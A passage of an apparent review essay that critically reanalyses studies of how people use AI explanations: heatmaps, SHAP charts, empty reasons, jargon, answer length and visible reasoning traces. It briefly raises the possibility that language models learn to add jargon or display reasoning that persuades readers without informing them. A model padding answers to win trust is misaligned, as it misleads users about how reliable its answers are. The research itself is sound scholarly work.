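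Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found both problems in a study using the building game Minecraft. Each participant had to build a four-level house as quickly as possible with an AI partner that fetched materials and made some of the parts. The explanation was either a short phrase about the partner's current decision or a diagram of its decision rules, with the active branch highlighted.

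Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, found that novices did better with explanations but experts did worse. The novices improved with the short phrase but not with the diagram, even though each diagram was small, with only four possible outcomes. The experts' results fit the expertise reversal effect, and the novices' lack of improvement with the diagram fits the idea that explanation load matters most to people who know little.

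The explanations did contain useful information. In a separate study, Paleja and colleagues had 48 people watch the game and answer questions every two minutes. Explanations helped them answer questions about how the partner made decisions and what it would do next, but not about what was happening at that moment. But a player has to keep building while she reads, so looking at the explanation takes time away from the game. Someone who can study a forest chart for as long as she likes doesn't have that problem, and an expert might find the chart unnecessary but not disruptive.

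Fernandes and Sardinha tested spoken and written explanations with 38 people in a cooking game and found no significant effect on performance. Most of the participants were used to video games, so the study could easily have missed a benefit for novices.

### Marks that anyone can check

The form of an explanation may explain some of the differences between studies. Readers can follow an arrow on an image and look for themselves, whereas a list of weights shows how much each input counted without giving them anything to look at. If this difference matters, marks on an image should help non-experts whenever the marked feature is easy to recognise.

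Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested heatmap explanations with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience. The workers judged from 200 images whether each circuit board was faulty. All of them saw an AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas that looked abnormal, such as a spot with a missing component.

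Only 28 of the 200 boards were faulty, so someone who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards that people approved and the share of faulty boards that they rejected. Approving every board would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. Workers who saw only the score reached 88.6%, and workers with the heatmap reached 96.3%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

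Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with non-experts from MTurk, a website for paid online work. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Senoner and colleagues describe this effect as slightly smaller than for factory workers, but the difference is 1.4 points with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, based on their standard errors. The share of faulty boards caught rose almost equally, by 11.0 points for factory workers and 11.3 for online workers.

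This is strong evidence that people don't need task expertise to benefit from an explanation. It also fits the idea about marks, since most people can probably see that a component is missing once they know where to look. But the explanation the online workers saw wasn't demanding, so we can infer little from this result about how they would have responded to a demanding one.

*Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) reported a similar result with bird photographs. People had to find the photo in a gallery that showed the same kind of bird as another photo. After a wrong choice, they tried again with the AI's highlights on the image. People at three levels of bird expertise corrected an average of 52.6%, 52.9% and 54.9% of their mistakes. Again, they could do much of the task by comparing the photos, without knowing the birds' names.

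The evidence from medicine is weaker than it first appears. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 doctors reviewed chest X-rays that came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the cases also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The 106 radiologists were the task experts. The other 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays with little formal training.

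Arrows improved accuracy by 5.7% among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4% among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-experts benefited considerably. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that arrows helped one group more, and the researchers did not test in their published models whether the effect of arrows depended on expertise. The radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other doctors. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

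The advice was also always correct, so a doctor's diagnosis counted as accurate whenever she agreed with it. The arrows may have helped doctors see the disease, or just made them more willing to agree. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice. Even the non-radiologists had medical degrees, so we can't infer much from them about a patient looking at her own X-ray.

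### When the advice is wrong

Senoner and colleagues did include wrong predictions. In their second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays, with either an AI score alone or a score and a heatmap. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but when the AI was wrong, its effect was quite different from that in the factory.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
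|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers: correct predictions followed** | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| **Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled** | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists: correct predictions followed** | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| **Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled** | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps got better at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. Radiologists who saw heatmaps mostly just followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but they still performed better because it was usually right.

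The figures for wrong predictions rest on very few images. The accuracy rates that Senoner and colleagues report imply that each of the two AIs made only five mistakes (two missed faults or lesions and three false alarms). One unusually misleading X-ray could therefore account for much of the radiologists' result, for which Senoner and colleagues report no significance test.

If the difference is real, it may be due more to the images than to the people. A mark on an image shows readers where to look, but they still have to recognize what is there. A worker who sees a heatmap over an intact component can probably tell at once that the alarm is false, while a shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous even to a radiologist who looks straight at it.

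A user also has to know whether the feature an explanation highlights matters. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app commented on explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird. One participant remarked that very few species are "differentiated based on their feet". A novice who sees a box around a foot can confirm that it contains a foot, but may not realise that feet are a poor basis for naming a species.

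This may be why faulty explanations do more harm to non-experts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 136 people identified birds with an AI's help. Some of the explanations were deliberately incorrect or misleading and did not fit the bird in the picture. These explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In principle, non-experts could have noticed the mismatch by looking at the bird, but they may not have known what the features named in the explanation look like on a real bird.

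The result also counts against the claim that non-experts dismiss explanations. At least some of them must have relied on the content, because an explanation can't mislead someone who doesn't use it. A later study on architectural styles also supports this. Incorrect written explanations reduced people's accuracy both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone, so they had apparently read the text and learned something false from it.

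### Explanations that protected nobody

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested explanations in a task that gave participants everything they needed to check the AI's advice. Participants compared the two-page CVs of 16 applicants with the criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company and decided whether each applicant was suitable. The advice was right for three in four applicants.

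In the first experiment with explanations, the AI shaded the words in the CV that had most affected its advice, with darker colours for more important words. This did not help people recognise wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people made the right decision 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people who had no advice. Some participants found the shading overwhelming, and many complained that 60 seconds per CV was too short. Cecil and colleagues removed the time limit in the next experiment, but the explanations still made no significant difference.

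The shading's failure is a problem for the simple idea that visible marks help. But a dark patch over "five years in manufacturing" shows only that the AI gave weight to those words, so the reader still has to find the criterion on the list and decide whether the applicant meets it.

Cecil and colleagues then tried an explanation that was easier to check. A bar for each criterion was green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. If all the bars were green and the AI still rated the applicant unsuitable, its advice contradicted its own explanation. Anyone could notice that, even without recruitment experience. Yet people who saw the bars were right 74.3% of the time, not significantly more than the 72.6% for people who saw only the advice. But the bars made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

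A lack of expertise or a high explanation load doesn't easily explain the result of this experiment. People may have accepted the bars as correct without comparing them with the CV. A row of coloured bars is quick to read, but checking whether a bar is wrong means going back to two pages of text.

The study does not show whether experts would have done better, because everyone who saw explanations was a student. Human resources staff took part only in an experiment without explanations, which compared advice from an AI with advice from a person. They followed wrong advice about 44% of the time, compared with 42% for students in the same experiment. Because the results were similar, Cecil and colleagues used students from then on.

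But staff and students were equally accurate without advice (both 68.2%), so comparing them can't show how expertise changes the use of explanations. The staff averaged only three years' experience, and the list of criteria probably supplied most of the knowledge the task required.

### Lists of weights

Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* preferred boxes drawn on the photo to a list of bird parts with numbers. They complained that there were too many numbers and that their meaning was unclear. This fits the idea that marks on an image are easier to use than numerical weights, but it shows only what people preferred, and some found the boxes ambiguous too.

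If lists of weights put novices off, novices should spend less effort on them than experts do, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. In the study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. Everyone had a tutorial on SHAP, the method behind the forest chart, and a set of SHAP charts.

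Novices read the charts closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to them before answering questions. Experts tended to study one chart and skim the similar ones. Many ignored SHAP and wrote their own code, partly because they couldn't work out how it calculated its values. Several also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the charts, so they differed more in how they used the charts than in how long they looked at them.

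On ten questions about the model, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question and could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Some questions also required interpreting the charts, so close reading may have helped more than it would in ordinary work.

The novices read closely but uncritically. One wrongly recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and accepted a prediction because it seemed to match. Naqvi and colleagues say the novices relied on SHAP too much and the experts used it too little.

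The groups differed mainly in AI background, since neither needed special training to understand the passengers' age, sex and ticket class. The novices had some training in data science and had volunteered for a study about it, so they were probably more curious about a SHAP chart than most lay users.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared people who differed in task expertise. Sixteen clinicians judged either kidney patients' risk of dying within a year or pregnant women's risk of giving birth early. Each clinician assessed five cases with a plain summary of the patient's records and five with the AI. The AI showed a curve of the patient's risk over time, a ranked list of risk factors and a written recommendation. Clicking a factor showed its history.

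In screen recordings, senior clinicians, those with more than five years' experience, inspected points on the risk curve about 3.5 times as often as juniors and compared past trends with current values about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues describe this as challenging the AI's logic. Juniors used the AI more to organise their work. One resident looked at the overall risk curve first to judge how the patient was doing.

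The effects on their work are much less certain:

| | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per case** | 111 seconds | 75 seconds | 114 seconds | 132 seconds |
| **Correct assessments** | 73% | 60% | 56% | 80% |
| **Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100)** | 51.5 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 38.4 |

None of these changes in time or accuracy was significant, although the figures look as if the juniors saved time by trusting the AI and became less accurate as a result, while the seniors took longer and made better decisions. The times come from three juniors and nine seniors, and the accuracy figures from three juniors and five seniors. The juniors' fall in accuracy amounts to two cases out of 15.

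Zhu and colleagues say the AI reduced workload most clearly for juniors, whose ratings fell by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.028), while the fall among seniors was not significant. But the average fall was slightly larger among seniors (6.0 points against 5.8), so the study gives no good reason to think the AI relieved juniors more. The ratings also cover the whole task, not just the explanation.

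Both the seniors and the expert data scientists wanted something to check the AI against. The seniors could move from a risk factor to the patient's test results, which they knew how to interpret. Their behaviour fits the claim that people engage more when they know enough to judge what they read. The data scientists knew more and engaged less, which seems to contradict that claim, but they couldn't see how SHAP had arrived at its numbers, so many went back to the data and did their own analysis.

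People can therefore check a list of weights if each weight leads them to the evidence behind it, at least when they understand that evidence. One resident in Zhu and colleagues' study said that seeing a drop in haemoglobin helped her quickly connect it with an event such as bleeding.

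## Why do explanations persuade people who have not understood them?

A lay user can accept an AI's answer because it comes with an explanation, even if she ignores what the explanation says. Suppose the person judging the patch of forest has guessed pine and would stick with that guess if the AI answered spruce without a chart. If the answer comes with a chart of precise-looking bars, she assumes that the system must have good reasons and switches to spruce, whatever the bars show.

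She has dismissed the chart's content, but the chart has still changed her decision. A researcher who only compares people with and without the chart will find that it changed their decisions, and could easily conclude that they used its content. To find out whether the content mattered, the researcher needs a third group that sees an explanation with no useful content.

### Reasons with nothing in them

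Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information. The term goes back to experiments by Langer and colleagues in the 1970s, in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one, at least if the request was small. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a program that recommends food. Both real and empty explanations made the program seem more trustworthy. But the study had only 30 people in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds worked equally well.

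In a larger test, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) in *Beyond Satisfaction* asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension to get the most out of it over a lifetime. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then did ten more without help. During practice, a third of them also got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run.

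In the test, people who had received useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, although people with useful explanations also earned larger bonuses than people with none. Yet both groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI.

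That result is less striking than it sounds because two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score are about enjoying the AI or working with it, and only one mentions its explanations. People given useful explanations agreed somewhat more with statements that the explanations had helped, though this could be chance (p = 0.091). Empty explanations also didn't make people measurably happier with the practice session than no explanation did.

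Other results are just as mixed. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI. In another experiment, by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations raised trust only if people thought the explanations came from a human.

Poor explanations can even make people trust or follow an AI less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer of them followed the AI if it gave "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how it made its predictions. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered people's stated trust in the most accurate of three AI systems. People distrusted the least accurate system equally with or without explanations.

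In both cases, people probably had some basis for judging the AI themselves. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and they can soon tell when a system is almost always wrong. Empty reasons may persuade someone with no such basis more, like the lay user in the forest, but none of these studies compared people with more and less task expertise.

### Numbers that nobody can read

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud":

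- One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language.
- One only announced the move, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed a set of numbers without labels.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was. It always made the move with the highest estimate, so the numbers were the real basis of its choices, although they couldn't show why one move scored higher than another. The plain-language reasons came from a program that wrote what a person might have said in the robot's place.

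Participants ranked the robots on intelligence, friendliness, ease of understanding, their own confidence that each could do the job, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall in both groups. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but also more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers came from a sound method and would help them find faults later, even if they couldn't make sense of the numbers yet. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for a possible move.

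Some of the online workers, by contrast, were impressed by the AI because they could not understand its output. One "deemed it to be intelligent" for this reason. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers.

For the online workers, such comments are the main evidence of this. They ranked the robot that gave numbers below the one that announced its moves on everything except intelligence, where their rankings showed no clear differences between the three robots. Unreadable numbers may have made the robot seem clever to some workers, but as a group they had less confidence in it than in the one that announced its moves.

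The online workers also made little distinction between a robot that gave reasons and one that only announced its moves. They found the first friendlier, but not significantly more understandable or more likely to succeed. Some liked the announcements because they could see the robot do what it had said it would. This is a check, but a very limited one, since a robot can announce a bad move and then make it.

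The AI students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice those of the other participants. In the study of student dropout, however, written explanations misled people without AI experience most, so who is easier to persuade may depend on the form of the explanation. Nobody in the robot study had to act on the explanations, so we can't tell from the rankings whether the numbers would have changed anyone's decisions.

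### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Technical words can have a similar effect to numbers. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people on scientific explanations, with no AI involved. One circular explanation of why scented candles cause bladder cancer was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. The version with jargon added "specifically, changing base excision repair".

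The first three experiments used circular explanations, partial ones and complete ones that covered each step. People rated them from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | Change in satisfaction with added jargon | Change in comprehensibility with added jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circular** | 2.81 | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| **Partial** | 3.91 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
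| **Complete** | 4.40 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, but these still scored about 3.5, well below a complete explanation in plain words. Lay people could therefore tell a good explanation from a poor one, although jargon made the difference less clear to them.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying, so readers can't have been learning anything from the words. Respect for the writer's expertise isn't enough to explain the effect, because jargon also made writers of complete explanations seem more expert without making their explanations more satisfying.

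Jargon had less effect on satisfaction after people did a task that exposed the gap. In one experiment, they tried to answer a follow-up question that the circular explanation gave them no way to answer. In another, they wrote their own explanation. The published coefficients imply that, in both experiments, jargon raised satisfaction by about one point before the task and about half a point afterwards.

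These results suggest that a demanding text doesn't necessarily put lay users off. When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people found it less comprehensible (−0.48) but more satisfying (+0.40). Explanation load may still stop people from using a text they like.

In the forest chart, a code such as "soil type 22" could work like jargon. The lay user doesn't know what it means, but she may assume that somebody does and that it explains the prediction. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that relying on other people's knowledge like this need not be irrational. But it is riskier with an AI's explanation if no forester has checked whether the model uses the soil code sensibly. Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that language models could learn to add jargon because readers like it. The reasoning that some models display before an answer might persuade people similarly.

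### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil, who named this the illusion of explanatory depth, found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain how devices such as crossbows, or natural phenomena such as tides, work. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a system feel they know how the parts work together. A chart that names every input to a prediction seems likely to produce this feeling.

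*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people using SHAP, the method behind the forest chart. Participants saw a table of loan requests with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online on their own. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7.

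| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **Studying predictions without explanations** | Not included | 4.33 |
| **Exploring the explanations** | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| **Writing down how the AI works** | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| **Predicting the AI's output in eight questions** | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| **Seeing how many they got right** | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people got fewer than three of the eight questions right (2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 online), while guessing would have produced 1.86. Answering the questions did not lower confidence in either group. Most people apparently couldn't tell they were getting the answers wrong until they saw the results.

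Writing an explanation lowered ratings only when a moderator was present. Those participants spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes for participants online. Prompting people to reflect may therefore do little if they rush.

The study shows that people overrated their understanding, but it doesn't show that the explanations were the main cause. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and their ratings rose by only 0.42 points afterward. Some of that increase could have come from spending more time with the data. Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without seeing explanations, and such a group might have been just as overconfident.

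Besides being overconfident, readers can draw specific conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by showing 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation for an AI that predicts the risk of disease. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

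For instance, a global chart might rank blood glucose as the most important input, followed by body mass index (BMI) and insulin. The chart shows how much each input matters, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk. People who agreed that a higher BMI raises the risk were probably relying on what they already believed about health.

People did fairly well on what the explanations contained. They were right 68% of the time with the importance chart and 85% with a map showing how two inputs change the prediction. With a counterfactual explanation or the full model, they were right about half the time.

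People were much worse at recognising when an explanation lacked the information needed to answer. They correctly answered "cannot infer" 39% of the time for counterfactuals and, judging from the coefficients, about 20% to 27% of the time for the other three explanation types. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so with those three, something was leading people to wrong answers. With the importance chart and the full model, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than people who correctly said they could not.

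Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. The importance chart and the map were easy to understand and often misread, but the full model was hard to understand and misread nearly as often, with no significant difference from either. Counterfactuals were misread less often, but people also found them the least detailed, and someone who gets little out of an explanation may answer "cannot infer" for that reason alone. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been more tempting.

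The study shows that people can use an explanation's content and still make mistakes. Someone who reads the importance chart and infers a false rule about BMI has engaged with the explanation. If she then accepts bad advice, a researcher who sees only her decision can't tell her apart from someone who never looked at the chart.

### What ratings can't show

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI, how satisfied they are with its explanations or how well they understand them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such ratings predict good decisions. The study's AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates that it classed as similar or listed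 the main ingredients it had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, a "proxy task" that researchers often use in place of a real decision. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust when predicting the AI's decision (out of 5)** | 3.55 | 3.40 |
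| **Trust when making their own decision (out of 5)** | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| **Correct decisions when the AI was right** | 78% | 81% |
| **Correct decisions when the AI was wrong** | 63% | 48% |

People making their own decisions trusted the lists more, and 63% preferred them, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer errors. In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred the similar plates, but they predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, so the task did not reveal the plates' advantage in accuracy.

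Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too demanding and followed the AI to avoid the effort. This would fit the common account, but the evidence is indirect. The higher ratings of how demanding the lists were came from people doing the proxy task, and the difference was small (2.94 compared with 2.79 out of 5).

The lists may simply have been persuasive. In a follow-up study, one participant reasoned that if the AI could recognise steak, "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do". This participant trusted the estimate of fat because the AI had identified the food correctly, though the estimate is much harder to check. A photograph of a different dish may make it easier to notice that the AI has confused two foods.

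Higher trust can accompany better decisions. In the same experiment, people with explanations trusted the AI more than people who had only its advice (3.56 compared with 3.17) and were right more often (74% compared with 68%). The gain in accuracy is uncertain, because only 19 people had advice without explanations, and the analysis appears to have treated each person's 24 answers as if they came from different people. Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with the same main results.

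Ratings can also reflect something other than the explanation. In the pension study, people who did better in the test rated the explanations as more helpful. They had seen their errors after every answer, so they may have been rating their own success. Ratings therefore can't replace the more direct test of changing an explanation's content and seeing whether decisions change too.

Asking people to think aloud has a different drawback, which is that talking may make them examine explanations they would otherwise pass over. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mostly graduate students, think aloud while making their own decisions about the food. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task, whereas most people who made the same decisions in silence did not. The think-aloud group was small and unusual, however.

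## Do longer answers and visible reasoning help people judge a language model?

Someone who asks a chatbot which trees grow at 3,200 metres in Colorado gets an answer in prose, so she doesn't have to read a chart, but the answer may be longer than she wants. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) links long answers to training on people's preferences, which tends to reward length, and lists extra reading and scrolling among the drawbacks. Some models also show their reasoning traces. The extra text might give a lay user something to check, or it might only make the answer look better supported.

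### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. The 179 participants, recruited on Prolific, read questions and the model's explanations of its answers, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. Two-thirds got multiple-choice questions on which people without training in the subject do little better than guessing, and the rest got trivia questions. The explanations came in three lengths and expressed low, medium or high certainty.

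People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation didn't mean the answer was better. People estimated more accurately whether an answer was correct when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but I see no reason why people would stop taking length as a good sign.

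Confidence also rose more than accuracy in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. On about 700 questions, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no sign that people who got longer answers from a chatbot were more persuaded. But tailoring the answers to the user added only 21 words and also made them easier to read, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length.

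### Is there a best length for catching errors?

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT answers to questions from a critical thinking test. One question was whether a passage about free speech assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracies. ChatGPT's answer gave step-by-step reasoning that the passage doesn't mention history, and concluded that it makes no such assumption. In seven of the 15 answers, the researchers kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion to a wrong one.

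They then sorted the answers by length into three groups. Their statistical model gives these estimates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers that people caught** | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| **Right answers that people accepted** | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers without overwhelming them. The evidence for this is weak. Length varied from question to question, so nobody saw both a short and a long answer to the same question. If the seven wrong answers were spread evenly across the lengths, each length had only two or three, and one unusually obvious mistake could have produced the peak at medium length.

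The intervals also overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the gap between medium and short answers is larger than chance would usually produce, while the gap between medium and long ones may not be. The long answers had at most 150 words, a little over half the length of the sample text in the study of student dropout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an answer fills the screen.

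People missed many errors at every length. They didn't need outside knowledge to catch them, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. Some people noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". The others may have skipped the reasoning, or followed it and then deferred to the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues' first look at the written comments suggests that deferring was common.

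### What people ask when an answer confuses them

In the 84,000 health and finance conversations that Wang and colleagues analysed, where people asked questions they really had, longer answers went with fewer repeated requests. If length alone made answers hard to follow, we would expect the opposite. In both subjects, each extra word in the AI's average answer went with about 0.3% lower odds of a repeated request, so 100 extra words went with odds about a quarter lower (0.997 to the power of 100 is 0.74).

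In the finance conversations, longer answers were associated with fewer complaints of confusion when the text had a low proportion of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and with more complaints when the proportion was high. Answers with short words and sentences also drew more of these complaints as they got longer. A readability formula can't measure how many conditions and alternatives a reader has to keep in mind.

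A message such as "I don't get your answer" is good evidence that a user had trouble. But she read enough to notice and cared enough to ask, so she is a poor example of someone who dismisses explanations. These figures don't include users who take the first line of a long answer and leave. Long answers might lead to fewer questions because they cover more, or because they put people off.

Repeated requests are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted a message as a repeat if its wording was similar enough to an earlier one, so asking for the same analysis of a second investment might count as a repeat even if the person wasn't confused. Their models also don't seem to adjust for the number of messages in a conversation. If short answers lead to longer conversations, there are more chances for a repeat even when every answer is clear.

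When people were trying to learn about finance, the odds of their asking for clarification of a confusing answer were about 2.6 times as high as in other finance conversations. When they only wanted to look something up, the odds were about a quarter lower. Learners probably know less and may find the answers harder, but they also have more reason to make sure they understand. The researchers didn't measure anyone's knowledge, so this is only weak evidence that knowledge affects how often people ask.

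### Judging answers to hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning traces on people who could barely check the answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning trace is public. Four answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

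There were five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full trace, including the model's hesitations and second thoughts
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- a for-and-against explanation, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong

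| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60% | 46% | 54% |
| **Full trace** | 75% | 46% | 60% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66% | 49% | 56% |
| **One-sided explanation** | 74% | 42% | 58% |
| **For and against** | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The published tables are slightly inconsistent. Because half the answers were wrong, the percentage of wrong answers people rejected should equal twice their overall accuracy minus the percentage of right answers they accepted. Using the paper's other figure for right answers accepted, people would have rejected 45% of wrong answers with the full trace (2 × 60.4 − 76.0) and 47% with the answer alone. In the for-and-against condition, the result is 53% with either figure.

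Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the for-and-against explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fit this well. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones, so people who saw it made as many correct judgements as people who saw the for-and-against explanation. Even the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

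The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, every type of explanation reduced false trust, from 47% with the answer alone to between 41% and 44%.

None of these differences is well established. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 14 points, twice the advantage of the for-and-against explanation over the answer alone. Only the increases in right answers accepted with the trace and with the one-sided explanation are larger than their margin of error, and they exceed it only slightly.

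The for-and-against explanation is still worth testing in a larger study. People who saw it accepted 57% of answers overall, the same as the group with no explanation, so it didn't just make them more suspicious. It was also up to twice as long as the one-sided explanation, so any benefit didn't come from having less to read.

The benefit of the "against" half is less clear. In the published example, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The objections are that someone might misuse a symmetry rule, or slip in a later step and get a different answer, but none identifies a mistake in this solution. A reader who can do the calculation could use the objections as a checklist, but a lay user can only judge which half sounds better.

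*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) was an earlier test of explanations for and against, in which people checked factual claims. People who saw both sides were less confident when they were wrong than people who read retrieved passages, but they were also less confident when they were right. The explanations made people more cautious in general, which doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

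### People who couldn't solve the problem

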